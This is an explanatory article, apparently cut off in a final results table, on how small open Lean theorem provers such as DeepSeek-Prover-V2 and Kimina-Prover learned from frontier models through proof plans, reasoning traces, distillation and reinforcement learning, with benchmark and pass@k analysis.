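# Small open Lean provers trained on data from frontier models, and what they show about provable safety

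## What is a Lean prover, and how can one model learn from another?

A Lean prover is a language model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a proof is code that a computer can check. Three families of open provers came out in 2025: DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Kimina-Prover from the Numina and Kimi teams, and Goedel-Prover-V2 from Princeton University, NVIDIA and several other institutions. The two largest models have 671 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), but each family includes small provers with 32 billion or fewer, which are cheap to run. Larger general-purpose models supplied part of the training data for all three families. Some of these were frontier models, meaning the strongest of their day.

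Some researchers hope to make AI systems safe by proving, in a language like Lean, that a system follows a formal specification of what it may do. If a small, cheap open model can write proofs that a computer checks, but the strongest models helped train it, does this work still need the strongest models? The answer depends largely on what was transferred from the large models to the small ones, and on how much of it Lean could check in the process.

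### A proof as code

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem small_sum (a b : Nat) (ha : a = 2) (hb : b = a + 1) : a + b = 5 := by
  have h : b = 3 := by rw [hb, ha]
  rw [ha, h]
```

The first line is the statement, which introduces two natural numbers, a and b, and two hypotheses, ha (a = 2) and hb (b = a + 1). The claim, a + b = 5, comes just before `:=`. Everything after that line's `by` is the proof. It consists of tactics, which *Tactics*, a chapter of Lean's official tutorial, describes as instructions for building a proof. The tactic `rw`, short for rewrite, uses an equation to replace one expression with another. The line that begins with `have` sets up a subgoal, an intermediate statement to prove, here b = 3. Rewriting b as a + 1 and then a as 2 turns the subgoal into 2 + 1 = 3, which Lean proves by calculation. The last line does the same for the main claim, turning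 it into 2 + 3 = 5.

Someone who has the outline of a proof but not the details can write `sorry` in place of a missing part. If `sorry` replaces `by rw [hb, ha]` above, Lean still processes the theorem but gives a warning. `sorry` relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove any statement, so Lean's reference manual rules it out of finished proofs.

Tactics can be complex programs, so they may contain bugs. To guard against these, Lean requires every tactic to produce a low-level proof term. A small core program called the kernel, which has no other job, then checks that term. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but according to Lean's *Language Reference* it cannot endanger the soundness of the system.

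The kernel checks a proof regardless of who wrote it, so the proof can come from an untrusted model. On the Lean community's chat forum, Rute (2025) described a setup in which one party writes the theorem and an untrusted agent supplies the proof.

The checking can have faults. The kernel also checks only whether the proof establishes the statement, which Lean's guide to validating proofs treats as a separate question from what the statement means. If the person who wrote `small_sum` had meant b to be a − 1, the kernel could not detect the mistake.

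### Whole proofs and single steps

Early neural provers wrote one tactic at a time. The model receives the current goal and suggests several tactics, Lean runs each one and reports what remains to prove, and a search program picks the most promising position to expand next. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) allowed 512 expansions per search, with eight suggested tactics at each. *Baldur* (2023), which worked in the proof assistant Isabelle, instead used a model that wrote an entire proof from the theorem statement alone. If the proof failed, the system generated another. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, lists the ability to explore many tactics at each point among the advantages of stepwise search.

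The three families of 2025 all write whole proofs, usually after a long reasoning trace, which is the step-by-step thinking a model writes out before its final answer. Goedel-Prover-V2 can also use Lean's error messages to revise a failed attempt (Lin, Tang and colleagues, *Goedel-Prover-V2*, 2025).

Writing whole proofs turned out to be efficient. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares its provers with BFS-Prover, a 7-billion-parameter stepwise system, on miniF2F, a benchmark of school-competition problems. BFS-Prover solved 70.8% of the problems with up to 2,048 × 2 × 600 model calls on each, or nearly 2.5 million. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model of the same size, solved 75.6% with 32 whole attempts per problem. Counting calls exaggerates the difference, because a tactic is short while a whole attempt averages about 4,500 tokens (fragments of words). But even if every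 tactic were only one token long, BFS-Prover's maximum number of calls would produce about seventeen times as much text as the 32 attempts.

Whichever way a model writes a proof, Lean's tactics fill in much of it. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, give the example of proving that if a² + b² = 2, then ab ≤ 1. The tactic `nlinarith`, which handles inequalities, fails on this problem by itself. It succeeds when the model supplies a few facts about squares, of which the essential one is that (a − b)² is never negative. The model has to find these facts, and the tactic then does the algebra. When Zheng and colleagues tested the same kind of model in Metamath, a proof language with no such tactics, it solved 1.3% of the test problems at the first attempt, against 24.6% in Lean.

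### Four ways to train a prover

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Developers train an existing language model on theorem statements paired with proofs, adjusting its parameters so that it gives each next token of the example a higher probability. The model learns to imitate the examples, including their flaws. A first round of fine-tuning on example reasoning traces, before reinforcement learning, is called a cold start.

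Expert iteration needs statements to prove but very few existing proofs. The model attempts a large set of problems, Lean checks the attempts, the developers train the model on the successful ones, and the cycle repeats. Polu and colleagues ran eight rounds on theorems from mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The success rate on held-out theorems, with one search per theorem, rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. Problems the model never solves yield no proofs to train on, so they also supplied statements of widely varying difficulty. Training on proofs of the easier ones prepared the model for the harder ones.

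Reinforcement learning with a verifier reward makes use of failures as well. Each attempt earns 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it does not, and training shifts the model towards the attempts that earned more. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second neural network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one. It draws a group of attempts at the same problem and scores each attempt against the others:

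advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Ren and colleagues draw 32 attempts per theorem. Suppose Lean accepts 8 of them. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so every accepted proof has an advantage of about +1.7 and every failure about −0.6. If Lean accepts only one, that proof has an advantage of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.2, so a rare success on a hard theorem has a strong effect on the model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this training makes the model's later attempts more like the accepted ones and less like the rejected ones. When all 32 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the theorem. Developers therefore choose their problems carefully. Lin and colleagues, who used a modified form of GRPO, optimized only on problems that the model solved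 at least once but in no more than 75% of its attempts.

Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. In practice it is often ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It differs from expert iteration, in which a model trains on its own successful outputs. The teacher can itself be a prover. In *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025), the Numina and Kimi teams trained provers with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the outputs of their 72-billion-parameter prover. Ren and colleagues likewise trained their 7B prover on attempts that the 671B version had produced during its reinforcement learning, and then trained the small model further with reinforcement learning. Something that a general-purpose model contributed to the 671B prover may thus reach the 7B prover, even if the 7B prover never trains directly on the general-purpose model's outputs.

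### What a teacher can supply

Teachers have given provers problem statements, proof plans, reasoning traces and finished proofs. Lean can check some of these much better than others.

Finished proofs are the easy kind of training data to take from another model, because Lean can check each one. Developers can use proofs from any source and discard the ones Lean rejects before training. Lin and colleagues started this way, with proofs from the DeepSeek provers. Lean's check excludes incorrect proofs, but not clumsy or uninstructive ones.

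A proof plan in Lean is an outline, usually several `have` lines that each end in `sorry` in place of a proof. Ren and colleagues obtained such outlines from DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model. Lean can confirm that the subgoals are well formed and, if the outline includes the closing steps, that the claim follows from them. It doesn't check whether the subgoals are true. For example, an outline for proving that n² + n is even for every whole number n might have a single subgoal, that n is even. The claim follows from that subgoal, so Lean would accept the outline with its usual warning about `sorry`, even though the subgoal is false for every odd n. The mistake shows up only when a prover tries to prove the subgoal, and even then a false subgoal is hard to tell from a difficult one, because attempts at both keep failing.

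Lean can check the proof at the end of a reasoning trace, but not the prose that makes up most of the trace. A trace that ends in an accepted proof may therefore still contain wrong turns, or an argument that has little to do with the proof, and a student model that trains on the trace learns those too.

Problem statements are the hardest contribution to check, though they look the most harmless. Provers need far more problems than people have written in Lean, so developers use models to translate problems from ordinary mathematical language, a step known as autoformalization. Lean can check whether the result makes sense as a statement. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes the usual test, which is to put "by sorry" where the proof should go and see whether Lean processes it. Lean cannot check whether the statement matches the original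 problem, and the Kimina developers name this lack of an automatic signal as the basic difficulty of autoformalization.

Translating a problem into Lean is easy to get wrong. For example, subtraction on natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a translation that uses natural numbers where the problem needs integers states a different problem. If the mistranslated statement is false, the prover wastes its attempts on it. If it is true but much easier than the original, Lean accepts a correct proof that doesn't solve the original problem. Lin and colleagues ask a language model to judge the translations that pass Lean's test, which helps but means relying on one model's judgment of another model's output.

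People make these errors too. Zheng and colleagues formalized miniF2F by hand, but *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found that the formal and informal versions disagreed for more than half of the problems, and corrected both. When systems had to translate the informal problems themselves before proving them, the best one scored 40% on the original benchmark and 70% on the corrected one.

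### Benchmarks and pass@k

miniF2F contains 488 problems, half for testing and half for validation. Of the 244 test problems, 130 come from MATH, a collection of exercises in five grades of difficulty. Another 80 come from competitions: 45 from the AMC and 15 from the AIME, which are American school contests, and 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The remaining 34 are custom problems in algebra, number theory and induction. There is little geometry or combinatorics, because in 2021 most proof languages handled those subjects badly. Where a contest asks for an answer as well as a proof, the miniF2F statement generally gives the answer away, which can make the problem much easier.

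*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is harder. It formalizes 640 problems from the Putnam, the leading undergraduate mathematics competition in North America, and later releases have added a few more. Algebra and analysis have the most problems, followed by number theory, with fewer from linear algebra, geometry, abstract algebra and other fields. For the roughly 60% of Putnam problems that call for an explicit answer, the benchmark keeps the answer separate from the theorem, so testers can either supply it or make the model find it. When the benchmark appeared, OpenAI's GPT-4 had ten attempts at each problem in Lean and solved one of the 640. It proved that for any integers a and b of at least 2, there are positive integers x, y and z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. GPT-4 chose x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, and standard tactics completed the proof.

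A score on either benchmark means little without the number of attempts behind it. Pass@k is the share of problems for which Lean accepts at least one of k attempts. The measure suits provers well, because Lean picks out the successful attempt and nobody has to read the failures. To estimate it without too much noise, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) recommends generating n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, and counting the successes, c. The estimate for that problem is then

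pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all failures.

If a model has the same probability p of solving a given problem at every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the formula simplifies to the one in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scores 58.6% at pass@1 on the miniF2F test problems. If it had exactly that chance on every problem, each attempt would fail with probability 0.414. All 32 attempts would fail with probability 0.414^32, less than one in a trillion, so the model would solve practically every problem. If it instead always solved 58.6% of the problems and never solved the others, pass@32 would stay at 58.6%.

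The real figure for 32 attempts is 75.6%, or about 184 of the 244 problems. So there is a middle group that the model solves now and then, and about 60 problems that it almost never solves. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the score rises to 82.0%, a gain of only about 16 problems. A problem with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt would almost certainly be solved within 8,192 attempts, so most of the remaining 44 must have far lower odds. False statements cannot account for all 44, since the 671B version proved 217 of the same 244 problems.

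Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in other models and explained it. On any single problem, the failure rate falls exponentially as attempts increase. The average over a benchmark improves far more slowly because a minority of problems have tiny success rates. In many cases, the negative logarithm of pass@k shrinks only as a power of k. Fitting that rule to the 7B model's scores between 32 and 8,192 attempts gives an exponent of about −0.06, which is a very flat curve. If the trend continued, going from 82% to 90% would take tens of thousands of times as many attempts. Changes in training have raised the score much more. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model of nearly the same size, reaches 84.6% with 32 attempts.

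## What did DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learn from DeepSeek-V3's proof plans?

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025 in two sizes, 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. To create its initial training data, DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, split hard theorems into subgoals and explained the split in ordinary language, and a small prover then proved the subgoals. Only a few hundred of the resulting examples went into the cold-start training. Most of the later training relied on Lean to check proofs, and the 671B prover was also built on V3's base model, so working out what the plans contributed takes some care.

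### Why V3 wrote plans and not proofs

General-purpose models of the time knew much more mathematics than they could express in Lean. In early 2024, COPRA, a system that used GPT-4 Turbo with a search tool and informal proofs, solved 30.7% of the miniF2F test problems, according to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026). Ren and colleagues took it as known that such models struggle to write complete Lean proofs, so they told V3 to leave out the details.

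V3 was much better at informal mathematics than at formal proof. Ren and colleagues gave an updated V3 fifteen recent AIME problems and took its most common answer from 16 attempts at each. It got eight right. Their finished 671B prover proved six of the same fifteen in Lean, given up to 512 attempts at each and the correct answers in the statements.

General models have since become better at writing Lean proofs. *VERITAS* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna one attempt at each miniF2F test problem, with no extra training. They wrote complete proofs for 55.7% and 48.4% of the problems, respectively. In 2025, the 671B prover solved 61.9% with one attempt at each. A developer starting today might well ask a general model for whole proofs.

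The division of labour goes back to *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, a 2023 framework that used a language model's informal sketch to guide a formal proof. In DeepSeek's version, V3 analyses the problem in words and then writes the Lean outline in the same response.

### A worked example

Take the theorem that n(n + 1) is even for every natural number n. A plan in words could be that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 divides their product. Here is the same plan as a Lean sketch:

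```lean
theorem even_prod (n : Nat) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  have one_of_two : 2 ∣ n ∨ 2 ∣ n + 1 := by sorry
  have product : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  sorry
```

The symbol ∣ means "divides" and ∨ means "or". The last `sorry` stands for the final step, which proves the theorem from the subgoals. The sketches that Ren and colleagues print also leave this step out, so Lean cannot yet confirm that the theorem follows from the subgoals.

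Each subgoal then becomes a separate lemma for the small prover. The simplest way to extract `product` is to keep the theorem's hypotheses and replace its claim:

```lean
lemma product (n : Nat) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
  sorry
```

A prover that receives this lemma has to discover for itself that one of the factors must be even. The other form adds the earlier subgoal as a premise:

```lean
lemma product (n : Nat) (one_of_two : 2 ∣ n ∨ 2 ∣ n + 1) :
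    2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
  sorry
```

Now two short cases are enough. The prover can assume the premise before it has been proved, because the finished proof must also include a proof of the premise. DeepSeek used the form with premises to prove the original theorems, and used both forms as training problems.

Once the prover has filled every gap, a program can put the proofs back where the `sorry` placeholders were:

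```lean
theorem even_prod (n : Nat) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  have one_of_two : 2 ∣ n ∨ 2 ∣ n + 1 := by omega
  have product : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
    rcases one_of_two with h | h
    · exact Dvd.dvd.mul_right h (n + 1)
    · exact Dvd.dvd.mul_left h n
  exact even_iff_two_dvd.mpr product
```

The tactic `omega` settles simple facts about whole numbers, and `rcases` splits the proof into the two cases. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) prints the code outline of a later system that extends the same loop. In that system, Lean first checks the sketch, and the system uses any error messages to revise it. If the system can't prove a subgoal directly, it splits the subgoal again, up to 20 levels deep by default.

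Competition problems call for longer plans, and a longer plan can still miss the main idea. Ren and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem from the 1974 International Mathematical Olympiad. Four positive numbers a, b, c and d are arranged in a circle, and each is divided by the sum of itself and its two neighbours. The task is to prove that the total of the four fractions, s, lies between 1 and 2. The sketch has ten subgoals. Eight establish that each fraction is greater than 0 and less than 1, which implies only that s lies between 0 and 4. The other two, s > 1 and s < 2, together are the theorem. The natural trick for proving s > 1 is to replace every denominator with a + b + c + d, which makes each fraction smaller and their sum exactly 1. The sketch does not contain that trick, so the small prover has to find it, with little help from the eight premises it receives.

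It is therefore uncertain how much the premises help in general. *deepseek prover v2 overview*, an independent summary, notes that Ren and colleagues give no evidence that isolates the premises' benefit.

### A few hundred examples

DeepSeek used a 7B prover to fill the gaps because proof search takes many attempts and a small model needs less compute for each one. The pipeline diagram labels this prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The released model of that name cannot have filled the gaps, since it learned from the 671B prover, which itself learned from the filled-in sketches. DeepSeek presumably used an earlier 7B model from the same project.

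The cold-start data included only problems that the 7B prover had failed to prove whole but whose subgoals it had all proved. The theorem about n(n + 1) would not qualify because it is too easy. For each qualifying problem, the developers combined the subgoal proofs into a full proof and appended it to V3's reasoning. Each example thus contained V3's unchecked explanation, V3's subgoal statements and the 7B prover's tactics.

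Ren and colleagues report that this yielded "hundreds" of examples. Every subgoal in a plan had to be proved, so the selection probably favours short plans and plans with easy parts. A prover with an independent 80% chance of proving each subgoal would complete a three-part plan about half the time and a ten-part plan about one time in nine.

The other condition makes the examples informative because the prover failed on each of these problems without V3's plan and succeeded with it. The plan may not account for all of the improvement, since splitting a theorem also gives the prover a fresh set of attempts at each part, and it no longer has to prove every part in the same attempt.

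V3's subgoals also served as training problems, which needed no explanation in words. Subgoals are easier than the hard problems but close to them, so Ren and colleagues added them, with and without premises, to the problems for expert iteration. They hoped in particular that this would help the prover work up to the harder validation problems in miniF2F. V3 supplied the subgoals, but the prover learned from proofs it had generated itself.

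### Training the 671B prover

Training began with expert iteration in a direct mode, in which the model writes Lean code without reasoning first. Each round retried the problems that earlier rounds had left unsolved. The problems came from the subgoals, autoformalization and public collections. The developers chose the direct mode for speed. On miniF2F, the released 7B model averages 443 tokens per attempt in this mode, about a tenth of what it writes when it reasons.

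DeepSeek then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model, on the direct proofs and the cold-start examples together. It had earlier trained V3, the teacher, from the same base model, so the student already had most of the teacher's mathematical knowledge before it saw any plans. This may be why a few hundred examples were enough. They had to show the model how to turn informal reasoning into a Lean proof, which is much less to learn than the mathematics itself.

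The developers then trained the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning with GRPO, using hard problems that it could sometimes solve. In each round, the model made 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, with up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. Those 8,192 attempts were at least eight times the number of cold-start examples. The main training signal was the verifier reward.

The developers noticed that the model's proofs often departed from its own plans. The verifier reward cannot correct this, because Lean accepts any valid proof. If the model planned to prove the theorem about n(n + 1) through `one_of_two` and then used induction instead, it would still earn the full reward. Early in this phase, Ren and colleagues therefore added a consistency reward, which penalized proofs that left out any of the planned `have` statements. They report that it improved accuracy, especially on theorems that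 need many steps, but they give no figures. If that is right, the cold start had taught the model to write plans but not to rely on them, and the model needed a separate, hand-designed reward to make its proofs follow its plans.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how the finished 671B prover uses a plan. The problem, from the 1992 Olympiad, is to prove that (2, 4, 8) and (3, 5, 15) are the only integer triples (p, q, r) with 1 < p < q < r such that (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. The model starts with a long informal analysis, in which it calls the quotient k, shows that k is at most 3, and works through the cases k = 1, 2 and 3. The analysis is untidy. For k = 3, the model first finds no solution with p = 2, then goes back and finds (2, 4, 8), and a little later it miscalculates 28 + 1 as 49.

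The Lean sketch after the analysis has four subgoals: p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3, r ≥ 4 and the theorem itself. The three bounds are trivial and the last subgoal is the original problem, so the sketch is hardly a plan, and a consistency reward would have almost nothing to enforce here. But the complete Lean proof does follow the informal analysis, introducing k, proving k ≤ 3 and splitting into the same three cases. In this example, the planning that mattered was done in ordinary language. One example can't show how common this is, though the sketch of the 1974 problem has a similar weakness.

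The finished proof fills about nine pages. On the Lean community's forum, Floris van Doorn posted an excerpt that repeatedly restates the same facts about p, q and r, and joked that the model had "learned how to break proofs into small steps". He also called the proofs impressive and very different from those of some earlier provers, which had mostly learned to give `nlinarith` a couple of useful facts. This change in style is probably the most visible result of training on plans.

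### How the small model learned from the large one

The released 7B model started instead from the base model of DeepSeek's previous prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time. The average proof attempt with reasoning is longer than that, so the developers first extended the limit to 32,768. They then fine-tuned the model on the 671B prover's attempts and on short direct proofs from expert iteration, and finally trained it with reinforcement learning.

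V3's plans therefore reached the small model only indirectly, after rewards from Lean had changed how the 671B prover reasoned. Unlike the 671B prover, the small model did not start from V3's parameters. It is the better evidence of what a small prover can learn from large models, although its immediate teacher was itself a specialised prover.

### Scores in 2025

These are the results that Ren and colleagues reported in April 2025 for the miniF2F test problems, with both models in reasoning mode:

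| Attempts per problem | 7B | 671B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6% | 61.9% | 3.3 |
| 32 | 75.6% | 82.4% | 6.8 |
| 1,024 | 79.9% | 86.6% | 6.7 |
| 8,192 | 82.0% | 88.9% | 6.9 |

Ren and colleagues say the gap between the 7B and 671B models widens considerably with more attempts. In percentage points, almost all of the widening happens between 1 attempt and 32. In relative terms, however, the 7B model fails about 9% more often than the 671B model with one attempt and over 60% more often with 8,192, when it leaves 44 problems unsolved and the larger model leaves 27.

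Even with 8,192 attempts per problem, the 7B prover scores slightly lower than the 671B prover does with 32. The small model thus came close to its teacher on problems that the teacher proves readily, but lagged behind on those that the teacher proves only occasionally. Proofs of those problems would also have been scarcer in the attempts it learned from.

The 671B prover failed to solve 27 problems, 21 of which come from competitions: ten from the Olympiad, ten from the AMC and one from the AIME. It solved 128 of the 130 exercises from MATH.

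Both models can also write proofs in direct mode, without reasoning first, which gives some idea of what reasoning adds. With one attempt, reasoning adds about three points for the 7B model and two for the 671B. With 8,192 attempts, it adds 7.0 and 10.6 points. These gains don't come merely from writing more text, since the 7B model solves 75.6% of the problems with 32 reasoned attempts (about 144,000 tokens per problem) but only 73.2% with 1,024 direct attempts (about 453,000 tokens).

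The reasoning mode was trained first on V3's examples and then with reinforcement learning, so its gain may not come from the examples alone. A fair test would train the same model with and without the cold start on V3's examples, but Ren and colleagues do not report one. Ayush Agrawal asked on the forum how much GRPO had added to the cold start alone, and nobody there could answer.

During training, V3's sketches and the 7B prover's proofs together solved 220 of the 244 validation problems in miniF2F, or 90.2%. The 671B prover then had 8,192 attempts at each of the remaining 24 and solved two more. Ren and colleagues take the combined result as a sign that general models can support formal proof. However, the validation problems were part of the training curriculum, and the 90.2% is a cumulative success rate with no fixed number of attempts, so it should not be compared with the 88.9% on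 held-out test problems. Ren and colleagues give no test score for V3 and the 7B prover working together.

The validation total may also be one too high. The Lean forum users who found two faulty PutnamBench proofs from the 7B model also re-checked the published miniF2F proofs. All 217 test proofs passed, but one validation proof failed. It used `apply?`, a tactic that searches for a useful lemma. In the older version of Lean that DeepSeek used, `apply?` could leave a gap in a proof without warning. DeepSeek's revised paper no longer counts that problem, which would lower the validation score from 90.2% to 89.8%.

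Familiarity with the validation problems may have helped in another way. Ospanov and colleagues restored the full difficulty of miniF2F problems whose statements had made them too easy. On these, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's results dropped by 22.2% in the test half and 33.4% in the validation half. We would expect a larger drop in the validation half if the model had got used to the old statements in training, but the halves contain different problems and may not have become harder by the same amount.

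Other systems passed DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 88.9% within months, some by using sketches while proving rather than in training. *From Solvers to Research* reports that HILBERT, which paired Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the 32B Goedel-Prover-V2, reached 99.2% on the test problems in September 2025. On the problems it had to decompose, HILBERT averaged 548 calls to the general model and 391 to the prover. It needs its large general model for every such problem, whereas DeepSeek-Prover-V2 needed V3 only during training. *MechMath* (2026), which also builds its proofs around `sorry` placeholders, matched HILBERT's score with an average of 58 model calls on the harder problems it solved.

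## What did Kimina-Prover learn from reasoning traces written by Claude?

Numina, a non-profit that works on AI for mathematics, and the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimina-Prover Preview in mid-April 2025, about two weeks before DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Both projects used a general-purpose model to prepare the cold start. DeepSeek-V3 planned proofs that had not been written yet, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's newest model at the time, was given finished proofs and wrote reasoning that could have led to them.

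### Working backwards from finished proofs

*Kimina-Prover Preview* started with problems that already had two proofs, one in ordinary mathematical language and one in Lean, and used Claude to write the reasoning that connects them. This produced about 20,000 training examples, compared with DeepSeek's few hundred.

Much of the difference comes from the order of work. DeepSeek got an example only when a small prover had proved every subgoal in a plan. The Kimina team needed no search, because any problem with both an informal proof and a Lean proof could become an example. But someone had to write the Lean proofs first. Zhengying Liu, one of the developers, said on the Lean forum's thread about *Kimina-Prover Preview* that the supervised training relied on human-annotated data. He thought the model had picked up its human style from that data, including its heavy use of `have`.

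So Claude explained how to get from the mathematical idea to the proof, but supplied neither. The developers tried several models and found only Claude's output satisfactory. To write such an explanation, a model must read Lean well enough to see what each tactic is for, and apparently few models could do that in early 2025. The developers couldn't use Lean to choose between the models, because it can't check an explanation in words.

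### What a trace looks like

The developers call their format the formal reasoning pattern. The model alternates between reasoning in words and writing short pieces of Lean, then writes the complete proof at the end.

Take the earlier problem of proving that ab ≤ 1 if a² + b² = 2. A trace in this format might begin with the remark that the square of a − b can't be negative, and turn it into Lean at once:

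```lean
have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := sq_nonneg (a - b)
```

It might go on to say that expanding the square gives 2ab ≤ a² + b², and that the right-hand side is 2:

```lean
have h2 : 2 * (a * b) ≤ 2 := by nlinarith [h1, h]
```

Halving both sides finishes the argument, which the tactic `linarith` can do. After the thinking, the model puts the pieces together:

```lean
theorem prod_le_one (a b : ℝ) (h : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
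  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := sq_nonneg (a - b)
  have h2 : 2 * (a * b) ≤ 2 := by nlinarith [h1, h]
  linarith
```

The snippets are drafts, which Lean does not check while the model is thinking. They are useful because an idea that is easy to put into words but awkward to formalize causes trouble early, when the model can still change course. In DeepSeek's traces, by contrast, the Lean outline comes after the whole informal analysis.

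The format doesn't guarantee that a good idea ends up in the code. Numina and Kimi released a stronger 72B model in July 2025. In *Kimina Prover 72B Release Discussion Thread* (Bailey, 2025), Fred Rajasekaran described asking it to prove that the integral of √(4 − x²) from −2 to 2, divided by 2π, equals 1. The model found the standard substitution, x = 2 sin θ, on about the ninth page of its output, then got stuck in a loop for some 60 pages, apparently without trying the substitution in Lean.

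### Why the team added a second teacher

With Claude's traces alone, Kimina-Prover reflected poorly during reinforcement learning. Reflection here means doubting a step, checking it and trying something else. To improve it, the developers added informal mathematical reasoning from Kimi k1.5, the Kimi team's general reasoning model.

The weakness probably arose because Claude wrote its traces with the finished proof in front of it. It had no reason to go wrong, so any doubts it expressed were staged. Kimi k1.5's developers, by contrast, had used reinforcement learning to train it to find answers it did not have, which *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes as learning to explore with rewards. Its traces contained no Lean, but they came from real searches. The cold start thus combined Lean proofs in a human style, Claude's links between words and code, and Kimi k1.5's exploratory reasoning.

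### Where the problems came from

The team took most of its reinforcement learning problems from NuminaMath 1.5, where they are written in ordinary language, and trained a separate small model, Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B, to translate them into Lean statements.

The team later offered both models in a free public demo. A user can enter a problem in words, the autoformalizer translates it, and the prover receives both the informal and formal versions (Ünsal, 2025, *Kimina Prover Preview Demo*). Having both can help the prover find an argument, but if the translation is wrong, the prover receives two different problems and Lean checks only the formal one.

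The training did not prepare the prover for false statements. Jia Li, another developer, wrote on the forum that the team had trained it only to solve problems, so it keeps trying even when its reasoning suggests that something is wrong. He thought it would be better for the model to point out the error.

### Reinforcement learning

The 72B prover started as Qwen2.5-72B, an open general-purpose model from Alibaba. After the cold start, it went through rounds of reinforcement learning, each with 1,000 problems and eight attempts per problem. By the third round, the model had made more attempts than there were traces from Claude. Mantas Baksys confirmed on the forum that training used only Lean's final pass-or-fail result for each proof and discarded the error messages.

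The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, comes from Kimi k1.5. In simplified notation, it is

loss = average of [ r − τ log Z − τ log(π_new / π_old) ]²

Here r is the verifier reward, 1 or 0. π_old is the model's probability of producing an attempt (trace and proof together) at the start of the round, and π_new is that probability after the update. The positive number τ controls how much the model can change in one round. Z is the average of exp(r/τ) over the old model's attempts and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

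The loss is zero when π_new = π_old × exp(r/τ) / Z for every attempt. If Lean accepts two of eight attempts and τ is 1, Z is about 1.43. The target is then for each accepted attempt to become 1.9 times as likely as before and each failure 0.7 times as likely, which would raise the success rate on that problem from 25% to about 48%. With τ at 0.5, the target success rate would be about 71%. If all eight attempts fail, Z is 1 and the target probabilities are unchanged, so, as with GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

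*Kimina-Prover Preview* prints this formula without the square. The attempts come from the old model, so r and Z do not depend on the update. Without the square, training can change only the average of −τ log(π_new / π_old). That average is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and it is smallest when the new model is identical to the old one. Training on the printed formula would therefore leave the model unchanged. Since the prover did improve, the missing square is almost certainly a misprint.

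The developers also had to keep the model from drifting from the format it had learned from Claude's traces, much as DeepSeek had needed its consistency reward. They kept an attempt for training only if it contained Lean snippets that covered at least 60% of the final code. If the model had written only `h1` as a snippet in the example above, it would have covered one of the proof's three lines, and the developers would have dropped the attempt even though the proof is correct.

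A second precaution was to discard half of the failed attempts at random. Training on a failed attempt makes that output less likely but doesn't show the model what to write instead, so the probability can shift to outputs that are worse or that no longer follow the format. Discarding some failures gives the accepted proofs more influence.

Some of the finished prover's habits came from the reward rather than from any teacher. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, posted the prover's proof of a 1983 AIME problem about logarithms, which runs to more than a hundred lines. Michael Stoll complained that many steps were redundant. In one place, the proof sets up the subgoal log w = 24 log x, immediately sets up the same equation again inside it, then proves the inner copy and uses it to prove the outer one. Stoll posted a much shorter version, and Thomas Zhu shortened that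 further by replacing its second half with a single line. Li attributed the redundancy to the reward, which depends only on correctness. The model can't see Lean's response while it writes, so redundant tactics raise the chance that one of them works.

Mert Ünsal described another habit that the model picked up during reinforcement learning. When asked for the smallest integer with some property, it sometimes checks every integer in turn, for example ruling out everything up to 68 to show that 69 is the smallest. Lean accepts the proof, which is valid but shows no insight.

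### The 1.5B and 7B students

The team released only the 1.5B and 7B models distilled from the 72B preview model, not the 72B model itself. Claude's influence reached the smaller models indirectly, through a teacher that had gone through reinforcement learning after learning from Claude's traces.

These are the April 2025 scores on the miniF2F test problems, with the differences in percentage points worked out from them:

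| Attempts per problem | 1.5B | 7B | 72B | 7B minus 1.5B | 72B minus 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6% | 52.5% | 52.94% | 9.9 | 0.44 |
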